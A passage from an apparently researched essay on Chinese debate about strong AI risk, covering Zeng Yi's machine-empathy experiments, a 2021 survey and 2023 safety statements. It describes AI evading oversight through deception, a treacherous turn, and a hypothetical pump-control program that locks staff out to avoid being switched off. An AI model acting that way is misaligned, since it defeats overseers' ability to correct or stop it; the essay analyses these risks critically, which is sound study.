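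This comes closer to the group's premise than the bystander did, because nobody had told the agent what the switch was for or given it points for a rescue. But the agent lost nothing by helping, had no other goal to give up, and had no easier way to end its pain. In a larger world it might have looked away, left the area, or found a way to make the other agent look green. Like Yudkowsky's machine with the smiling faces, an agent that helps only to stop its own discomfort can meet its goal without doing what its designers intended.

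Feng and colleagues call their pain model "just a prototype" and acknowledge that they simplified both emotion and the neurons that distinguish self from others, and that they worked only in a virtual environment. They don't show that the agent feels anything, and their results don't depend on whether it does.

### The Beijing AI Principles and harmonious coexistence

Zeng was also one of the main people behind the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang headed, issued them jointly with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng directed the Beijing Academy's research centre for AI ethics and safety.

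Most of the 15 principles concern ordinary matters such as consent, jobs and education. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and calls for strategic designs to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. Another principle calls for cooperation across countries and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". The document gave Chinese researchers an official-looking text to cite if they wanted to study superintelligence.

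However, the Beijing text is milder than the Asilomar principles. It mentions neither extinction nor loss of control in connection with AGI, and it "encourages" research without requiring anyone to fund it. It doesn't say whether anyone should build strong AI, so Huang and Zhou could both have signed it.

In his own writing, Zeng called the future he wanted "symbiosis" (共生), a society in which people live alongside machines that may be more intelligent than they are. Zeng, Lu and Sun published a set of principles for it in 2023, which the co-alignment paper summarises. Under these principles, people should respect life, show empathy, respect the privacy of AI and adapt their laws. AGI and superintelligence should show empathy and altruism, ensure safety, avoid misunderstanding humans and accept constraints. Both sides should respect each other's values, rights and autonomy, collaborate, and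 trust each other.

Song's contributors had hoped for something similar based on Confucianism and Daoism. Zeng adds duties for each side and some idea of how to build a machine that could carry out its duties. But those duties are as hard to enforce on the machine as the rules Li Chenyang took from Xunzi.

Zeng founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing to work on these questions, though it's hard to say exactly when. Zeng and Sun list its researchers among those who worked on their 2021 survey, but they published the results two years later and may have used a more recent affiliation. The center's purpose is clearer from its later work. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of dealing with advanced AI. "Constructive" thinking starts from trust and tries to give machines human values so that humans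 and machines can both flourish, while "preventive" thinking starts from distrust and sets limits that a machine must not cross.

The same paper defines existential risk more carefully than most earlier Chinese texts. It rates disasters by how much of humanity they affect, how badly they harm people and how long recovery takes, and an existential disaster has the highest rating on all three. Because recovery time is one of the measures, the definition can include disasters that people survive but never recover from.

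### Whether empathy makes a machine safer

Zeng's group wants to give machines models of themselves and of others, which are also useful for deceiving people. A machine planning a treacherous turn would need both models to know what its makers expect to see and whether they can still stop it. Zeng wants to build a machine with self-reflection and human emotions, though Zhao Tingyang had warned against giving machines either.

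In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues accept that a machine could use theory of mind to escape oversight through deception, concealment and manipulation. They cite evidence that language models can already create false beliefs in other agents. They propose combining understanding with constraints, real-time human oversight, and what they call "self-other resonance", in which the machine cares about others' interests as it does about its own.

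Resonance is the most interesting part of this answer, because the trickster understands his victim without suffering along with him. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) offers some independent support for this distinction. It describes simple simulated agents that had to eat to stay well and could share food with a partner. Seeing that the partner was in need did not by itself make them share. They shared reliably only when the researchers linked the agents' internal states, so that one agent's hunger affected the other. This supports Zeng's emphasis on affective empathy and counts against the hope that theory of mind would be enough.

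Tong, Lu and colleagues in Zeng's group tested a more demanding kind of rescue in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). They based it on the story of Sima Guang, who as a boy broke a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In their grid worlds, an agent earns one point for reaching a goal and loses a hundredth of a point at each step. It gets no points for rescuing anyone and loses none for breaking a vat. But it can fall into a vat and get stuck, which gives it experience of losing every option.

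The agent uses this experience to estimate how good a situation is for many imaginary tasks. The researchers used these estimates to add two terms to its reward: a penalty for damage that reduces its future options, and an incentive to improve the other agent's situation, judged as if it were in the other's place. They tested different conflicts between these aims in six layouts. Four contained a trapped person, and the share of runs that ended in a rescue was as follows:

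| Layout | Goal only | Goal and damage penalty | Goal and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Vat off the route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Empty vat beside the occupied one | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

An agent that pursued only its goal saved the person in the first layout, but only because the vat was in its way. The damage penalty alone produced an agent that left the vats intact and the person inside, which is a good argument against defining safety as doing no damage. In the last layout, Tong and colleagues describe the agent taking a longer route to spare an empty vat. The averages are less impressive, since 52 per cent of the vats survived with the damage penalty and 56 per cent without it.

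This is better evidence than the 2022 rescue, because the agent had to give up time and break something to help. The empathy was still a term that people had chosen to put in a formula. The empathy also works because a person and an agent in a vat are in much the same position. An AI that judges others by its own experience could badly misjudge people if it doesn't mind being switched off for a year or copied without permission. The golden rule, which Zeng and colleagues cite, is reliable only between those who want similar things.

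Language models raise a further problem, since no one has assigned their representations of self and other to labelled groups of neurons. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) discusses a method that makes a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike. The method can produce behaviour that appears aligned, but it relies mainly on intuition and works only if researchers have identified the right representations.

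Zeng and colleagues also propose human oversight as a safeguard, which makes their argument circular. They want empathy because people will not be able to supervise a superintelligence, and then they want people to supervise it in case it uses its understanding to deceive. Their best reply is that present AI is like a child, and should be given a sense of self and empathy while people can still control it, so that it keeps them as it grows more powerful. This resembles Bostrom's "augmentation" and has the weakness Huang's group had noted four years earlier, that good motives may change or break as ability increases. Grid-world experiments cannot settle whether that would happen, because the agents never become more intelligent than the people testing them.

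In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep to conventional human values and would ask for rights of its own. They conclude that people should develop their values together with it, rather than only asking it to adopt theirs. They call this "co-alignment". Human values do change, often for the better, but if one side is far more persuasive than the other, apparent agreement may only mean that people have given in. Zeng and colleagues say that humans should make the ultimate decisions, but they don't explain how people could tell whether their judgement was still their own.

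Zeng and his co-authors give a more practical answer in the red-lines paper, where they say that efforts to build good values into machines may fail and that external limits must then prevent a catastrophe. Zeng has continued this work internationally. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-lead the group that produced the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group.

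### Other alignment work and the number of people involved

Song-Chun Zhu took another approach to values in "In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment", which he wrote with Yuan Luyao and others and published in *Science Robotics* in July 2022. In a computer game, a group of robot scouts had to cross unknown territory for a human commander. The commander had several goals, such as saving time and exploring more ground, and the robots had to infer how much each one mattered. They proposed plans, explained them, and revised their estimate of the commander's priorities when the commander accepted or rejected a proposal. The commander also learned from the explanations how the robots made decisions.

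This work was closer than Zeng's experiments to the problem of finding out what a particular person wants, and it involved real people. But it still assumed that the commander's values were weights on a short list of goals the designers had chosen, and the robots had nothing to gain from misleading the commander. The work is also only partly Chinese, since much of the research took place at Zhu's former university in Los Angeles.

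Other Chinese researchers were improving the safety of existing systems without discussing strong AI. At Tsinghua, for example, Huang Minlie's group was building tests for harmful chatbot replies. Many more researchers worked on making image classifiers resistant to deliberate attempts to fool them. These methods might also help with more advanced AI, but most of the researchers would not have described their work as preparation for it.

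Nobody seems to have counted the technical researchers in China who had published something on how to make advanced AI safe or give it human values before ChatGPT. Eight names appear on Zeng's three main experiments from that period. Sun Kang and the Peking University paper's seven authors bring the total to 16, though several of them worked mostly on other subjects. With Zhu's collaborators in China and a few others whose work is harder to find, a reasonable guess is between 20 and 40. Probably fewer than ten made this research a main part of their work.

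The number of institutions can make the field look larger than it was. Zeng lists five affiliations on the 2025 paper, and his colleague Lu Enmeng lists four of them. The group did grow, and *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has 20 authors. But that paper covers the whole research programme, and many of the 20 work on spiking networks in general. Before ChatGPT, a single laboratory had done a large part of China's experimental work on moral machines. Its largest test environment for that work in 2022 had three agents.

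## Where the views parted, and what a 2021 survey found

Zeng also surveyed people outside his laboratory about strong AI. He and Sun Kang ran the 13-question survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021 and published the results in March 2023. Most respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk, and a slightly larger majority wanted it developed.

### Who answered

Anyone with a phone or a computer could fill in the questionnaire, which Zeng's team shared with friends and groups on WeChat. They received 1,049 answers, of which 1,032 were valid. Going by the published percentages, 146 respondents were AI scholars, 152 worked in AI research and development, 282 came from other natural sciences, 55 were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 397 had other occupations. The respondents included 63 experts with academic honours, such as fellows of the China Computer Federation,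 who were invited through four Chinese AI and computing organisations. Huang took part in the early discussions and helped the team reach these organisations.

The sample doesn't represent the Chinese public. Nearly three in ten respondents worked in AI, and many of the others were presumably contacts of people who study AI ethics. Anyone who found the subject silly, as William Wang did, had little reason to answer 13 questions about it, so the survey probably missed many of the sceptics. It is still a useful record of what people in and around the field thought before ChatGPT could influence them.

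### Fear and approval in the same people

| Statement | All 1,032 | Honoured experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI can be achieved | over 76% of AI researchers and developers, with no significant difference in other fields | 80.65% (50 of 62) |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% (706) | 72.13% (44 of 61) |
| It should be developed | 77.13% (796) | 79.03% (49 of 62) |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | 68.51% or 68.99% | 75.81% (47 of 62) |
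| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.99% or 68.51% | 69.35% (43 of 62) |

(The counts come from the percentages. Zeng and Sun give the two coexistence figures for all respondents in one order in one passage and in the opposite order in another, but the difference amounts to only five people.)

Zeng and Sun don't report how many people thought strong AI was both dangerous and worth building. The figures do give a minimum. Only 236 people did not say that strong AI should be developed. Even if every one of them saw an existential risk, that leaves

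706 − 236 = 470

people who saw the risk and wanted strong AI developed, or 45.5 per cent of the sample. This assumes that all 1,032 answered both questions. People were free to skip some, but 20 missing answers about risk would lower the minimum only to about 456. If people's opinion of the risk had no effect on whether they wanted strong AI, about 545 would have held both views. Among the 63 honoured experts, at least 30 did. So about two-thirds of the people who saw an existential risk, at the very least, disagreed with Zhou's advice to leave strong AI alone.

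This is less contradictory than it looks, because respondents couldn't give a probability when asked about risk. They could answer yes whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. By the same arithmetic, at least 381 people thought both that strong AI posed an existential risk and that it could live in harmony with humans. Many of them must have meant a danger that people could avoid.

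Respondents also described the risks and benefits in their own words. They wrote most often about strong AI becoming uncontrollable, in some cases to the point of destroying humanity, but many also wrote about unemployment and the gap between rich and poor. On benefits, 754 people gave a positive answer, most commonly higher productivity. Another 41 said there were no benefits, the benefits were unclear, or the harm would outweigh them, and 237 left the question blank.

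The honoured experts appear slightly more worried than everybody else, but too few of them answered to establish a difference. With 61 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the gap is less than four points. If three of the 44 worried experts had answered no, the group would have been less worried than the whole sample. Even the 11-point margin assumes a random sample of experts, which this was not.

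The evidence for a difference between disciplines is somewhat better. Of the 55 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 35 (64 per cent) wanted strong AI developed, against 78 per cent of everyone else. The 14-point gap is a little larger than the margin of error of about 13 points for such a small group. It fits the contrast between Zhao and Jiang on one side and engineers like Huang on the other, although most of the scholars in the humanities and social sciences were also in favour.

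### When people expected strong AI

Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years. They chose 2050 most often, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun write at one point that around 90 per cent thought the period after 2120 more promising, but they got this figure by adding up everyone who chose any date, which came to 89.08 per cent. The other 11 per cent presumably thought strong AI would never come.

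Zeng and Sun also conclude that Chinese researchers expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, but their evidence doesn't show whether this is true. They compare their 89 per cent, the share of people willing to name a date, with the dates from a 2018 survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh. Those dates, 2109 for AI researchers and 2118 for roboticists, are the years by which the typical respondent considered human-level AI 90 per cent likely.

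Another foreign survey shows how much the presentation of results matters. Zeng and Sun cite a 2016 poll in which 75 per cent of 80 fellows of an American AI association thought superintelligence achievable, much like their own respondents. Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who ran the poll, had published it under the headline "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity". He could do so because most of the fellows thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away.

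The honoured experts also answered a question about autonomous AI, meaning AI that can adapt to challenges from its environment as animals do. They chose the most advanced animal it could match by 2030. Thirteen of the 62 chose the fruit fly, ten the rat, and five each the nematode worm, the zebrafish and the marmoset. Three chose humans. Another 17 expected no autonomous AI before 2030, and four thought it impossible. The question assumes that AI will match animals in order of complexity, starting with the worm, so its scale can't place a language model that can write computer programs but couldn't survive in a rat's environment.

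### The writers compared

The published arguments show why people disagreed, which yes-or-no answers can't. The writers differed mostly about whether a dangerous machine has to be conscious, whether strong AI has to imitate the brain, and whether people can hold back. In the table, a dash marks a point that a writer's argument doesn't cover.

| | Does the danger require consciousness? | Does strong AI have to imitate the brain? | Can people hold back? |
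|---|---|---|---|
| He Qing and Liu Feng | Yes, and machines have none | — | — |
| Zhou | — | — | Researchers can choose not to pursue strong AI |
| Huang | In the 2021 paper, yes | No, but it is a workable route | No, the evolution of intelligence is unstoppable |
| Zhao | Yes, self-consciousness | — | Only under a new world order |
| Jiang | No | — | In principle, but not while other countries carry on |
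| Yuan | No, it comes from how people use AI | — | Yes, under socialism |
| Zeng | No, and a sense of self could make a machine safer | It should follow the brain's functions | Yes, by setting limits that machines must not cross |

### Consciousness

In these arguments, the Chinese word *yishi* (意识), "consciousness", could mean felt experience (such as pain), a machine's knowledge of itself and its situation, or a will of its own. A machine with a badly chosen goal needs some knowledge of its situation to do serious harm, but it doesn't need to feel anything.

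Suppose a water company puts a program in charge of its pumps and gives it one point for every hour without a flood alarm. This is the wrong goal for preventing floods, because the program also earns points if it disables the alarms. The staff would switch it off if they noticed. The program estimates a 10 per cent chance that they will do so at the start of the next 1,000 hours, so its expected score is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 points if it leaves them in control. Locking them out would take 20 hours, during which it would earn nothing, leaving it with 980 points. It locks them out because that gives the higher score, and the town may flood while the score keeps rising. The calculation accounts for the staff's ability to switch the program off, but it doesn't involve any wish to live or resentment of the staff.

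The program does need to be capable, since a simple one would never discover that it could lock anyone out. Zhao feared that a machine would become self-conscious, meaning able to reflect on its own system and remake it. That is also an ability, and a machine might have it without any inner life.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI developed "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram suggests he probably meant that AI would have long-term goals, be aware of its situation and be able to plan strategically. That would make his warning close to Bostrom's, but many readers would take the phrase to mean feelings, which would make it a different and weaker warning.

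Tying the danger to consciousness had some benefits. Authors who did so asked early on what people would owe to a machine with experiences of its own, which matters if anyone ever builds one. They also drew attention to self-knowledge, which a machine would need to plan a treacherous turn. And philosophers could speak about consciousness with as much authority as engineers could.

They lost a clear view of an unconscious machine that gets out of control. Qin Zizhong's *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), for example, distinguishes two public anxieties about AI. One is that AI will never become self-conscious but will make the world severely unequal, and the other is that it will become self-conscious and then control or even destroy humanity. Qin connects the first with everyday experience and empirical research, and the second mostly with science fiction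 and theoretical writing. Neither anxiety covers the program at the water company, which gets out of control without becoming self-conscious.

Qin also thought Zhao had defined human self-consciousness without showing how a machine could acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin's own test starts from the idea that a mind ranks both its goals and itself by value. The ranking must be connected, meaning that any two things can be compared, and transitive, meaning that a mind that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. But a program that gives every outcome a numerical score, including being switched off, already has such a ranking, so the test is a poor way to find out whether a machine feels anything. It might work better for detecting danger, since an inspector would want to know how highly a machine values its own survival compared with its assigned task.

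The 2016 People's Tribune essay shows the same gap. It argues that "weak" AI might well pass the Turing test, but that this has nothing to do with qualia (what experiences feel like from the inside) or intentionality (the way thoughts are about things). It then mentions a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to turn human values into code that machines can follow. The essay treats Russell's concern as another form of its own, that a few people will misuse technology. But Russell worried that a machine might do the wrong thing even when its owners meant well, which does not fit the essay's view that existing machines are only tools.

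The assumption persisted after ChatGPT's release. Li (2024) argues in *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* that people who think strong AI is about to arrive have misunderstood it, because strong AI depends on whether a machine is conscious, not how powerful it is. By this definition, a machine that isn't conscious could do every job in China better than the people now doing it and still not count as strong AI, so a law or a warning about strong AI wouldn't apply to it.

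Evidence since 2022 mostly counts against the assumption. Lin Zuoquan of Peking University reports in *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness", 2025) that the public generally believes chatbots are conscious, while experts generally believe they are not. Yet Zeng and his colleagues noted the same year that language models can already create false beliefs in other agents, so some of the skills that a treacherous turn requires have appeared without any agreed sign of consciousness. Engineers also seem to be planning for severe risks without waiting for such a sign. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues sort the severe risks of AGI for Google DeepMind into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and consciousness is not among them.

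Some Chinese philosophers have also turned from consciousness to values. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, describe value alignment, the attempt to keep AI consistent with human values, as the dominant approach to governing AI ethics. They worry that AI could instead change human values. In their scenario, an AI first deceives people about its values, people then hand over authority to it, and its values eventually replace theirs. They don't think better technical control is enough, and want people to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. Their proposal raises again the question of what sort of subject an AI is, which could be left aside in the case of the water company's program.

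### Imitating the brain

Huang's plan to copy a brain was the most literal version of an idea that many Chinese scientists shared. Poo Muming, who had studied the timing of synapses with Bi, directed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Neuroscience. In May 2017 he told a Beijing seminar that brain specialists and AI experts should work together to create AI as complex as the human brain. According to the CAS Institute of Automation (2017), he said that a brain reorganises its own network over decades, whereas an AI learns with a fixed structure and needs huge amounts of data and energy.

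Two years later, Jiao Licheng, Yang Shuyuan and Han Junwei made the point more strongly in the journal of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of China's basic research. Their article, *类脑智能与深度学习的几个问题与思考* ("Some questions and reflections on brain-inspired intelligence and deep learning"), came out of a forum discussion. They granted that deep learning was flourishing but thought it worked best on set tasks in closed environments. They called brain-inspired AI the field's future direction and expected it to lead to machines close to the human level. One feature they wanted to develop was a "consciousness prior", a deep learning term for a mechanism that selects a few important pieces of information at a time, much as conscious attention does.

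Some people were sceptical of strong AI altogether because they held a stricter version of the idea. One of the honoured experts in the 2021 survey doubted that current scientific methods could ever reveal how human intelligence forms. Another thought computers couldn't reflect the element of probability in human society because they were still built on mathematical logic. Both seem to assume that engineers must reproduce human intelligence to build strong AI. Huang's plan avoided the first objection, but he also based his design on the brain.

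The brain may not be the only design that works, just as aircraft can fly without flapping their wings. This makes a large difference to safety. If strong AI had to imitate the brain, the visible stages of that work would probably give people decades to prepare, and the finished machine might have something like human motives. The 2021 Peking University paper came close to relying on this when it concluded that human values would work only in a machine that simulated a whole brain. If a machine can reach the same abilities without copying the brain, people lose the early warning and can't count on the machine having human motives.

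Large language models have since become very general without one, but brain research is still useful, because Poo's complaint about data and energy applies to these models too. The older programme has also continued. Huang co-wrote a review of the field, *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024). In January 2025 Zhu, who had wanted "small data for big tasks" in 2017, was still asking China to try several routes, including models of human cognition, according to the journalist Yuan Yuan's interview, *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025). One of these routes may overtake language models, but anyone planning for safety can no longer assume that strong AI will have to wait for neuroscience.

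### Restraint

People who argued about restraint often meant different things by it. Zhou wanted researchers not to start. Wei Hui thought they might have to brake when they began to simulate consciousness, while Zhao wanted a safety device in every machine and a world order to enforce it. An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to the others.

The most common objection was Lin Longnian's, that other countries would carry on if China stopped. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country but a weaker one to a rule that applies to everyone. It also assumes that whoever builds strong AI first will control it. A government that owns an atomic bomb decides whether to use it, but if a strong AI escapes control, the country that built it is in as much danger as its rivals and may be the first to suffer. A government that believed this would see little to gain from winning the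 race.

Governments and companies may disagree about the danger. Suppose ten laboratories estimate the chance of losing control, and nine of them think it is too high to go ahead. The tenth, which has the lowest estimate, builds the machine. Its estimate is probably too low because it is the lowest of the ten. Advice to individual researchers is therefore a weak safeguard even when most of them are sensible, which gives some support to Zhao's belief that safety depends on politics.

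Wang Yanyu argued that the ways of governing AI that existed in 2020 would largely fail to contain its future risks. In his view, ethical rules didn't bind people, companies didn't police themselves, terrorists could use the technology, and no area of innovation was off limits. He called for a new field of research, which was a modest remedy for problems on this scale.

Zhang Bo thought some loss of control came with intelligence itself, because people who want intelligent machines can't make them obey completely and have to allow them some freedom and initiative. He was right that there is often a trade-off, since an assistant that must ask permission for everything saves little time. But people already give surgeons and pilots a good deal of freedom within strict limits. Those limits work partly because somebody can take away a surgeon's licence, so the comparison is reassuring only while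 people can still stop the machine.

Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the wishes of most people in their survey. Most respondents did say it "should be developed", but the survey attached no date or conditions, so someone who wanted strong AI only after another century of safety research could have answered yes. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the 796 people in favour would have opposed a pause. Zeng and Sun wanted preparation to begin early, because nobody can guarantee that solutions will be ready before strong AI arrives.

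Both sides can cite later events in their support. Huang, who had called the evolution of intelligence unstoppable, surprisingly signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Once again, a call for voluntary restraint failed to stop the leading companies. In a 2025 interview, Huang said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He also claimed that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet appeared. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

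Legal restraint had more support. In a later survey of students at elite Chinese universities, 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, but 85.31 per cent wanted the government to regulate it and only 6 per cent opposed regulation (Jamestown Foundation, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). The students showed a similar mix of hope and caution to Zeng and Sun's respondents, but the question was about AI in general. Many of those who wanted regulation may have been thinking of fraud or privacy rather than losing control of AI.

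## Who was prepared when the debate opened in 2023

Huang and Zeng Yi both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which came out on 22 March, less than four months after ChatGPT. Zeng also signed a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

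Other well-known Chinese scientists joined the debate at a conference in Beijing in June and a meeting near Oxford in October. If the earlier Chinese writing had prepared experts for 2023, the people who spoke should have a record of thinking about the danger, or at least have used arguments from people who had thought about it.

### Eight people before and after ChatGPT

| | Before December 2022 | In 2023 |
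|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Beijing AI Principles (2019), survey on strong AI (2021), experiments on machine empathy | Signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the October statement; wrote an essay on catastrophic risk |
| Huang Tiejun | "Super brain" essay (2015), note in favour of strong AI (2018), paper on its risks (2021) | Signed the pause letter |
| Gao Wen | Co-wrote the 2021 paper | Co-wrote a survey of alignment research |
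| Zhang Bo | Speech on losing control of neural networks (2022) | Called for research into how large models work |
| Zhou Bowen | Says he has thought about AGI since 2016 | Not established |
| Andrew Yao | Not established | Discussed AI safety with Stuart Russell; co-convened the October meeting; co-wrote an article on extreme risks |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Not established | Hosted a discussion with Tegmark; co-convened the October meeting; co-wrote the same article |
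| Xue Lan | Chaired the body that published ethical norms for AI (2021) | Co-wrote the same article |

A gap in the table doesn't mean that someone refused to sign or kept silent, because few lectures and private conversations leave a record.

Huang and Gao had both co-authored the 2021 paper on strong AI. A long survey of research on AI alignment came out on 30 October 2023, with Gao and Song-Chun Zhu among its senior authors, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Zhu had complained in 2017 about headlines predicting the end of humanity, but he had worked on robots' values before ChatGPT, so the survey wasn't a sudden change of mind.

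At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, Zhang Bo applied an old complaint to ChatGPT. He said that about a year earlier, when ChatGPT was still in the laboratory, he had asked it for the words of Tsinghua's school song and it had made them up. He typed in the correct words, but it still got them wrong when he asked again on later occasions. According to Wenhui Bao, he concluded that researchers had to find out how such models work inside. He also saw "sparks" of AGI in ChatGPT because it could handle many tasks in any field, whereas earlier systems did one task in one field.

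This fits Zhang's 2022 speech about neural networks that nobody could properly control. But a program that forgets a correction isn't resisting it, and the song says little about extinction. Before ChatGPT, Zhang called the faults of AI an immediate worry rather than a long-term one, and dismissed the danger of people using it to create weapons. Logogram also notes that he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to stress their weaknesses.

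It is harder to tell whether Zhou Bowen, who later became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was prepared. He spent more than ten years at IBM in America and then ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. He may well have thought about AGI since 2016, but the evidence for this is a later recollection, which is weaker than something he wrote at the time would be, and his public statements on safety are more recent.

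Andrew Yao is the most prominent of the eight. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and directs an institute at Tsinghua. On 10 June 2023 he discussed AI safety with Stuart Russell at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang headed. According to Sixth Tone, it was the academy's first conference to give a full day to the risks of AGI. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports Yao's view that people needed to solve their own problems before considering how to control AI.

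Yao's known warnings begin in 2023. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest mention none from before then in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), which profiles him for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. Their profile is short, and Yao could have raised the subject earlier with students or colleagues.

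Zhang Ya-Qin had a chance to ask Hawking about the danger in 2017, but he asked about something else. By 2023 he headed Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). On 8 June, two days before Yao's conversation with Russell, he chaired the event described in Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). Krueger was an AI researcher at Cambridge.

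Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms called for AI to remain under human control at all times, which could cover anything from a doctor checking a diagnosis to people restraining a superintelligence. In May 2023 his institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, used *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023) to publicise Russell's case for a pause, and named him as a member of its academic committee.

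Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin then joined Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, in bringing more than 20 scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the meeting of 18 to 20 October. Tsinghua AIR lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, an adviser to the Beijing Academy, among those who signed the resulting statement. CHAI published the English announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

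The signatories said that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, require outside audits and agree on red lines beyond which a system would be terminated. They also wanted at least a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety and governance. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi made similar proposals that month in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a 24-author article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

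Zeng and Huang, who had both written about strong AI for years, signed the March letter. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin became prominent in the debate in June, alongside foreign researchers who had argued about the danger for much longer. Already having a view may have helped Zeng and Huang respond sooner, but two people are too few to prove it, and an invitation to sign may have reached them first.

### Zeng's essay of June 2023

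In a Wenhui Bao interview with Shen (2023) on 12 May, Zeng explained why he had signed the pause letter. Companies were all rushing into large models, he said, but few talked about how to prevent the risks. He thought six months was too short to deal with the dangers, but that a pause was better than making no preparations. He considered AI as important a threat as climate change, and possibly a more urgent one. He also warned that large models could turn potential risks into *shicun fengxian* (实存风险) within weeks. The phrase can mean either "actual risks" or "existential risks", so his wording shared the problem with terms found in earlier writing.

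Zeng set out his case more fully in an essay that Global Times published in English on 4 June. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, posted it as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. He defended both open letters and denied that they were meant to hold AI back. He wrote that paying attention to the risks would keep AI development "steady and healthy". Many respondents to his 2021 survey had seen an existential risk in strong AI and still wanted it developed, and the essay argued for a position they could share.

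Zeng repeated the familiar long-term worry that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and he said many expected it to compete with people for resources. This resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but Zeng left out the reasoning and attributed the conclusion to "many". He was more specific than the Beijing AI Principles, which had not described any risk from superintelligence.

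Zeng put more weight on the short term and made his own argument for doing so. He wrote that existing AI only appears intelligent and has no real understanding. It makes mistakes that people can't predict. If it threatened human survival, it would do so without knowing what a human being is, or what life and death are, and people might not notice in time. His laboratory's experiments were based on the same premise.

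Earlier writers such as Yuan Wei had reassured people by arguing that AI understood nothing. Zeng agreed but saw that lack of understanding as the danger. Zeng's position avoids the long dispute about whether a machine must be conscious to threaten anyone.

A program that doesn't know what death is can do little harm, however, as long as it only writes text for people to check. It becomes dangerous when people connect it to weapons, power stations or laboratories. Zeng mentions autonomous weapons and networks that could spread a fault around the world. He also thinks AI could worsen hostility and prejudice among people. Each of these could kill a great many people, but he doesn't explain how any of them would kill everyone.

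He proposed a global AI safety committee that would include every country, extending the call for international cooperation in the 2019 principles. He said nothing about empathy or symbiosis between people and machines, the ideas his group was best known for. A newspaper essay defending two open letters had little room for these ideas, and they would not have helped anyone decide what to do about GPT-4.

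Zeng presented the long-term argument to the UN Security Council in July. He said that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that doing so might take decades. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* treats the speech as a sign of worry about catastrophic risk "within elite Chinese circles". The speech does show that Zeng was worried, but he had been saying similar things for years, so it is little evidence of whether anyone else in those circles had changed their mind.

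### Where the word "alignment" came from

By the end of 2023, Chinese researchers had a common word, *duiqi* (对齐, "alignment"), for making an AI pursue what people want. The word ordinarily means lining things up, such as the edges of a text. Specialists in machine translation also used it for matching the words of a sentence with their equivalents in another language.

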